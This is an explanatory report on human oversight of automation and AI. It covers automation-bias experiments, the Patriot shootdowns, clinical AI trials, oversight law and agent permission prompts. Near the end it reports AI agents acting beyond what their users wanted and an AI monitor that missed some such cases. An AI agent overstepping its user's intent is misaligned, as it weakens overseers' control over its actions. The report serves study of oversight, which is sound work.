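| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not report | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows from the other figures. Students without the aid had no wrong prompt to follow.)

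Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its six wrong prompts, even though a reliable gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter followed all six. On average they estimated that the computer caught 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect doesn't explain their mistakes.

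The aid in this experiment improved people's performance overall because it was usually right. People often cite the experiment as showing that the aid made performance worse, which is true only for the events the aid got wrong. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would stop helping overall once it failed on about 20% of events. This estimate assumes all mistakes are equally bad, which is reasonable for pressing buttons in a simulator but not for responding to an engine fire.

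The figures also fit the override calculation. An aid that acted by itself would have handled 88 events correctly. The students corrected about 47% of its failures and spoiled about 6% of its correct prompts, so they were roughly eight times as likely to correct as to spoil. With an aid that is right 88% of the time, that ratio must be above 7.3 for human overrides to improve the results. The students were only slightly above it, and their monitoring raised the total from 88 to 88.7.

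Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), researchers showed pilots a false engine-fire message during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, but later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify doing so.

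In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that adding another crew member, telling students that they must check every prompt, or displaying the word "verify" beside it did not reduce either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance cut the number of wrong prompts students followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they still missed as many unreported events.

### The Patriot shootdowns

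The crews of Patriot air defence batteries in the 2003 Iraq war had much less other information to check than the people in these experiments. In its automatic mode, Patriot could fire at an incoming missile unless an operator stopped it, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not send back the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The inquiry thought the system's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. Like the Leeds diagnosis program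 when it moved to a new hospital, Patriot relied on assumptions that did not fit local conditions.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had reported a ballistic missile. Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None* that an officer had ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this account is right, people had the final say over firing but did not realise that the order to "ready" would let the system fire.

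In *The Human Side of Automation*, an Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) attributed the friendly-fire engagements to the system misclassifying aircraft. They noted that Patriot had successfully engaged ballistic missiles in the same automatic mode, and argued that fast threats left no alternative to automation. But the army had turned operators into supervisors without a good understanding of what that job involved or how to train people for it. The two dangers they described, losing track of the situation and losing skill, were the ones Bainbridge had identified.

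Automation bias is only part of the explanation. A student who ignored a working gauge could have noticed the error by checking it, but the Patriot crew received no signal from the Tornado, which seemed to confirm what their computer had reported. A more sceptical crew might still have held fire, but doing so against a real missile could have got them killed.

### Experts against formulas

The opposite mistake is to reject good advice. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Meehl, 1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training and who would commit another crime after release from prison. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies and found that formulas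 were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only 6 to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, thought people should sometimes override a formula. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the injury should override the prediction.

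People make too many exceptions to good advice. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied companies that used a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire someone with a lower rating if they had a good reason. Managers who made more exceptions tended to hire people who left sooner than those hired by managers who made fewer, which suggests that their reasons were often not good enough. Staying in a job is only one measure of a good employee, but it was an important one for these companies.

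People may also reject a machine because they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts before choosing whether to rely on it or on a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

This finding is compatible with the experiments on automation bias because the situations were different. The students in the flight simulator were busy, and following the prompt was easiest, whereas Dietvorst's participants had time to think, and their whole task was to choose whom to rely on. Hospital staff who face hundreds of false alerts have another reason to reject advice, because dismissing it takes the least effort. The same person might therefore follow too much advice from one machine and too little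 from another.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effects below are in standard deviations. Researchers usually consider 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Average effect of combining them |
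|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With whichever was better, the people or the AI | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, when that was the people | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI help, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. The override calculation would suggest this, since people who are good at a task are also more likely to know when to disagree. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. When people created something, such as a piece of writing, the combination tended to do better than either alone, though far fewer experiments tested this.

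The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their AI systems are much weaker than today's. In many of the experiments, the AI simply gave an answer and the person made the final decision. Other ways of dividing the work may be better.

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one that used AI. The AI rated each mammogram's risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists still decided whom to call back.

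Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the AI procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal one. It reduced the number of readings by 44% and hardly increased false alarms. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. But *The Lancet* published further results in January 2026 showing that the AI group had no more cancers between screenings, and probably slightly fewer (1.55 per 1,000 women rather than 1.76).

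This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment can provide, and it shows that leaving the final decision to a person can work well on a large scale. It does not show how often radiologists wrongly overruled or wrongly followed the AI, or whether the AI would have done better alone.

Bad advice can mislead even experienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

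Training in AI does not fully protect people from bad advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each could consult a chatbot's suggestions while diagnosing six written cases. Doctors who saw only correct suggestions scored 85%, and those who saw errors in three of the cases scored 73%. The second group also had less good advice, so the gap does not measure automation bias alone.

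### Does the skill fade?

Some direct evidence now supports Bainbridge's claim about practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to point out polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors used it for only some examinations, and the researchers looked only at those done without it. In these, doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics had the system and 22.4% afterwards.

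If the AI caused the decline, these experienced doctors lost skill in only about three months. But the clinics did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. This suggests something besides the doctors' skill had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

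In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether people learn less in the first place when AI helps them. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before, and let half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. Within that group, developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who simply had it write the code. The study was small and covered one short session, but it tests the point behind step 3 of Bainbridge's argument, that people learn a system by working with it.

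### When the adviser is far better

Most of these studies assume that people have a reasonable chance of recognising bad advice. That assumption is harder to make when the machine is much better at the task than they are. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes the company's study in *Science*, which compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist doctors. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On the very hard cases, the doctors could use reference materials.

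| Cases | AI system correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Suppose one of these doctors had the final say over the system on the hard cases. Since the system is right 83% of the time, the doctor would have to be about five times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct diagnosis, just to break even. If the doctor could correct 36% of the system's errors, which is optimistic because those are probably the hardest cases, spoiling just over 7% of its correct diagnoses would cancel the benefit. The doctor's own first choice would be wrong in most of the cases that the system gets right, so the doctor would have to ignore it nearly every time to do any good.

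Doctors don't necessarily defer much to good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to the chatbot GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76% on written cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from using it even though it outscored them, perhaps partly because some didn't know how to use it well.

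With such an adviser, having the person solve the problem again and compare answers makes little sense. The person is more useful for noticing things the machine was never told, like Meehl's broken leg. A doctor may know that a blood sample came from the wrong patient, that someone has stopped taking a drug, or that a patient would refuse the treatment. Simulated cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, because they contain only the information somebody put into them.

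Bainbridge's problem also gets worse as the machine improves. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the person reviewing its answers must be at least 99 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer, or their changes will lower accuracy. Someone who reviews 1,000 answers will see only about ten errors, so they have few chances to learn to recognize them.

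## How did the idea of a human in the loop pass into law and AI practice?

While psychologists were testing how well people oversee machines, lawmakers and regulators were writing rules that relied on such oversight. Many of these rules resemble the ways early designers kept people in control. The resemblance alone doesn't show that the designers influenced the rules, because putting a person in charge is an obvious response to a machine that nobody fully trusts. The case for influence is stronger when lawmakers or regulators used the designers' terms, named the kind of machine they built, or took advice from someone who had built one.

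### Competent human intervention

In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft policy stating which medical software it would regulate. Its 1989 draft exempted free-standing programs from active oversight if they involved "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) gives the example of a program whose output a clinician can check and interpret. MYCIN and the Leeds program would have fitted this description. Pacemakers and software-controlled X-ray machines remained tightly regulated, according to Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996).

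By 1996 the FDA found the test hard to apply. Some manufacturers had sold accessories to regulated devices as if they were exempt. Software had also become so complex that the agency struggled to decide when clinicians understood a program well enough to notice a serious error. Bainbridge had raised much the same problem in 1983 about operators who monitor a computer that makes better decisions than they do.

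At least one early designer, Randolph Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, took part in the debate that followed. In 1997 he and Reed Gardner published recommendations for a group of health informatics organisations. They wanted hospitals to oversee most clinical software themselves, and the FDA to concentrate on high-risk systems that left little opportunity for competent human intervention. This documented link came after the FDA had chosen its wording. The agency's notice names no advisory program, so it does not show where the phrase came from.

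The FDA eventually gave up on a general software policy because products had multiplied and become more complex, as Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021) recounts. Congress then wrote a new test into the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the act took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

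1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the program.

The 1989 draft required only that a competent person be able to intervene, but under the Cures Act that person must also be able to examine the software's reasons. MYCIN's designers wanted something similar from the WHY and HOW commands, though nothing in the FDA's documents connects this requirement to MYCIN.

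### Would MYCIN need approval today?

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version. The agency issued another version on 29 January. This latest text, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that developers explain in plain language how a program reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the data represent their own patients. Such information would have helped hospitals outside Leeds judge whether the Leeds program suited their patients.

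The guidance also covers automation bias, which the FDA expects to increase when people must act urgently and have no time to consider other information. The agency therefore does not accept that a clinician can independently review advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision. For example, it does not plan to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary medical information, but the rules apply if the program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

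Another of the FDA's examples closely resembles MYCIN. The program recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA would not regulate it if only one option were clinically appropriate. MYCIN might still count as a device, because the decisions it advised on were often urgent.

These four conditions concern what a developer intends and discloses, so a program could meet them even if doctors rarely read the explanations. The FDA adds only that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information.

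### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

European data protection law began with the person a decision affects, rather than the operator or expert who makes it. France passed its data protection law in January 1978, after a public outcry over a plan to link government files on citizens. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any decision that assessed a person's behaviour on an automated personality profile. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for such a decision.

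The same law gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. MYCIN's group was working on explanations at about the same time, but for the doctor rather than the patient.

In 1995 a European directive extended a similar right across the European Union. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces this right back to the French law and reports that the European Commission wanted people to be able to take part in important decisions about them. The Commission also worried that the output of sophisticated software, "and even expert systems", looked so objective that a decision-maker might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This shows that the drafters had such programs in mind and were worried about what psychologists would call automation bias, but not that they had read any of the research on how people use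 them.

The rule covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Bygrave argued that the word could not have its strictest meaning, because people write the programs, so no decision would qualify. He thought the rule should cover cases where nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes a decision. On this reading, an employer who rejects every applicant with a low computer score cannot avoid the rule just by having a manager sign the letters.

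The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, kept the right in Article 22. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* adds that lawmakers were by then also concerned about technical faults and unfair discrimination. The right has exceptions, for instance when a person gives explicit consent or the decision is necessary for a contract. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

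In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of an automated process. In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the court ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Output that is formally only advice can therefore count as a decision, depending on how people use it.

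*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) examines the role of dignity in the history of these laws. Protecting dignity is a different aim from that of most early advisory systems, whose designers wanted better decisions. If people have a right to have someone consider their case, that right still matters when the machine is more accurate. But a reviewer who approves everything neither protects dignity nor improves decisions.

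### What must an AI overseer be able to do?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes into more detail about the person in charge. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, including many that help with hiring, credit and border control. According to European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

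- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate, although these are among the uses where a mistake can do the most harm.

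Article 14 uses the term "automation bias", which psychologists studying pilots introduced in the 1990s and which clearly came into the law from research on automation. The article reflects less of what that research found. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the bias to people only partly protected them, and adding another crew member didn't help. The two-person rule may work better because each person has to check separately, but only if neither knows what the other decided.

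*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn a hospital about overreliance but cannot give its staff more time. However, the act separately requires organisations using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

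None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as machinery.

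### Human judgment over weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop to approve each attack. The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps the phrase.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definitions. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the target or group of targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so Patriot's automatic mode comes close to it even though the crew can stop the system from firing.

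Critics object that the central phrase, "appropriate levels", is too vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to clarify it, and the Arms Control Association noted that the new version again left it undefined. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and thought changing it would have been very significant.

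The vagueness has a practical purpose, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile while a commander planning an air strike may have hours, and the same amount of human involvement would not suit both. But a rule that allows any "appropriate" level is hard to enforce, because an official can defend almost any design as appropriate. The directive is stricter about preparation and requires realistic tests, training and procedures for each system.

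The 2003 Patriot shootdowns probably influenced these rules, though the evidence does not prove that they led to any particular clause. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, later described the shootdowns in *Army of None*. The directive requires training, as well as controls that operators can readily understand, and both requirements address problems that the Patriot crews had.

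The rules may soon change. A Senate panel approved new ones in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That month, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions, because people still could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

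### People who teach the machine

In machine learning, "human in the loop" took on a different meaning that includes people who label data or correct a system while it learns. Robert Monarch's textbook *Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021) is largely about how to choose examples for people to label and how to get good labels from them.

One common method, active learning, saves labour by having people label only the cases where the model is uncertain. Suppose a spam filter gives one message a 99% chance of being spam and another a 52% chance. A label for the second message will probably improve the filter more, so the filter requests that one from a person. Horvitz's LookOut also prompted the user when it was uncertain, but it used the answer to decide what to do for that user at that moment.

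Chatbot developers ask people to compare answers. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a method in which a person looks at two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to give each clip a score, $r$, that predicts these choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. If they usually choose B, training lowers A's score relative to B's. The system then practises getting high scores without further human input. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. OpenAI later used a version of this method, with about 40 contractors, to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

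These people strongly influence how a system behaves in general but have no authority over any particular action. A contractor who ranked answers for InstructGPT could not stop the model from giving a user a bad answer. The contractor is more like the gunner in a 1940s control loop, who supplied corrections, than a doctor who can refuse MYCIN's advice. This resemblance does not show that the newer use of the phrase came directly from control engineering.

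The ambiguity lets a company that wants to reassure its customers truthfully say that its product has humans in the loop, even if those people only labelled the training data.

### Approving what an agent does

With AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, the phrase returned to its legal sense. LangChain, a company whose software helps developers build agents, uses "human-in-the-loop" for a component that pauses an agent before certain actions so that a person can approve, edit or reject them. This gives the person the same final say that early designers left to their users.

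The system card for Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, described several ways to keep users in control. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before actions such as placing an order or sending an email. Users had to take over to enter passwords or payment details. On some sensitive sites, such as email, Operator would pause if they stopped watching. In tests on 607 tasks involving risky actions, it asked for confirmation 92% of the time on average.

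Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, describes these defaults:

| What the agent wants to do | What the user has to approve |
|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Nothing |
| Change a file | The change, unless the user has accepted all edits for that session |
| Run a command that could change something | The command, unless the user has told the agent not to ask about it again |

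Asking for approval in this way is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But each time a user selects "don't ask again", that type of action moves to a higher level, and the user may do this dozens of times without deciding how much control to give up overall.

In *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. It warned that people stop paying close attention after a while. The approval rate doesn't measure how attentive users are, just as an override rate doesn't measure whether doctors consider their alerts. If an agent asks permission 1,000 times and 10 of the actions would do damage, a user who approves 93% refuses 70 requests, which could include all 10 of the dangerous ones or none.

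Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them had switched from approving each action to supervising. This may be a sensible use of their attention, although people who keep using an agent for months may also differ from those who give up on it. Supervisors can act only on what they notice, and some actions, such as deleting a database, are hard to undo.

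Developers have tried to reduce permission prompts in two ways. One is a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections an agent can reach. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its own use. A sandbox is somewhat like a cobot's virtual wall, except that it confines the machine rather than the person. The other way is to have a second AI model check each action, as Anthropic's auto mode does. In tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic recommended it as safer than turning off all prompts, but not as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

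Nobody has published what share of dangerous actions users approve. Without that figure, there is no way to tell whether replacing a tired user with a model that misses 17% of such actions makes an agent safer or more dangerous.

The link between these prompts and early research is partly documented. Horvitz helped write Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), which advise designers to make an AI system easy to dismiss and correct, and to have it do less when it is unsure of the user's goal. His 1999 principles gave much the same advice. The permission prompts in particular probably came from ordinary software, which had for decades displayed "Are you sure?" before deleting files.

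### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that it can be unfair to hold a person responsible for an automated system because they have the final say. She wrote that the nearest human operator may take the blame even if they had little real control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

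One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, made mistakes that stalled the aircraft. Elish thought that public accounts focused on those mistakes and paid too little attention to the automation, which had left the pilots unprepared and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

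In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also blamed Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to guard against automation complacency.

The driver was therefore at fault, which complicates the argument. A rule that never blamed operators would give them less reason to pay attention. Elish's point still holds for the company, because it gave someone the tedious job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and psychologists had known for decades that people do this badly. Courts can also hold people other than the operator responsible. After the Überlingen collision, a man whose family had died in the accident killed the air traffic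 controller, and a Swiss court later convicted four managers of the controller's company.

Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people only as rubber stamps. Such systems can leave everyone but the organisation worse off, because the machine makes the decision and an employee is held responsible for it.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

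Ben Green went further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and made an argument with three steps:

1. The policies depend on people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases.
2. Experiments show that people usually cannot do this reliably.
3. Requiring oversight therefore makes a faulty algorithm look safe without making it so, and lets agencies adopt systems they otherwise could not justify.

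Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the evidence and reject the plan.

The online experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* gives some support to the third step. It found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations if they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. They were also less likely to correct the worst recommendations. The experiment did not take place in a government office, but it shows that oversight can increase trust in a system while making its results worse.

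The second step is too broad if it means that oversight never works. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists kept the decision and the programme found more cancers with less work. Green's proposal would allow such a system because there was evidence that it worked. The harder case is a useful system that nobody has the money to test in a trial. A strict version of his rule would keep many small agencies from using even fairly harmless software.

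*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several jobs people may have besides catching errors, including taking responsibility, explaining a decision and treating the affected person with dignity. A benefits officer who never finds a mistake in a program's calculations may still do something valuable by listening to a claimant. But this takes time, and a rule that requires only "human oversight" doesn't provide it.

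Crootof and colleagues also warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers try to make up for a machine's weaknesses by adding a person. The name comes from a nickname for the Fitts list, "men are better at, machines are better at". They recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system. In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) applied Bainbridge's argument to five areas of law and found that simply inserting or removing a person tended to backfire. Legal scholars have clearly drawn on early automation research, even where the law does not reflect it.

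### Which lessons did the rules keep?

| Lesson from earlier systems | Where the rules keep it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| People need to see the reasons for advice (MYCIN, MAPGEN) | France's 1978 law, the Cures Act, Article 14 | Whether anyone uses the explanations |
| Advice that works in one place may fail in another (Leeds) | The FDA's recommendation to describe the data | A new test at each site |
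| Authority is of little use without time (TCAS, Patriot) | The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions | Any minimum time for an overseer under Article 14 |
| A machine has to be in a condition that people can take over (SUPERMAN) | Article 14's "safe state" | How to hand over a task that cannot simply stop |
| Skill fades without practice (Bainbridge) | Training under Directive 3000.09 and the AI Act | Regular practice without the machine |
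| People may judge better if they make their own plan first (critiquing systems) | Nowhere | The order in which a person sees the case and the advice |

The rules mostly kept what a regulator can check on paper, such as an explanation, a stop button or a named overseer. It is harder to check whether an organisation has left its staff enough time, or whether the staff would notice an error. Some omissions are reasonable, because a law that covers both credit scoring and power stations cannot set a number of seconds for every decision, and nobody has shown that planning first helps in all kinds of work.

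The most serious omission is that neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the AI Act requires an organisation to measure how many errors its overseers catch. Many airports already measure something similar with X-ray machines that occasionally insert a fake image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener spots it. A bank or hospital could do the same by mixing a few known errors into the recommendations its staff review, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on them.
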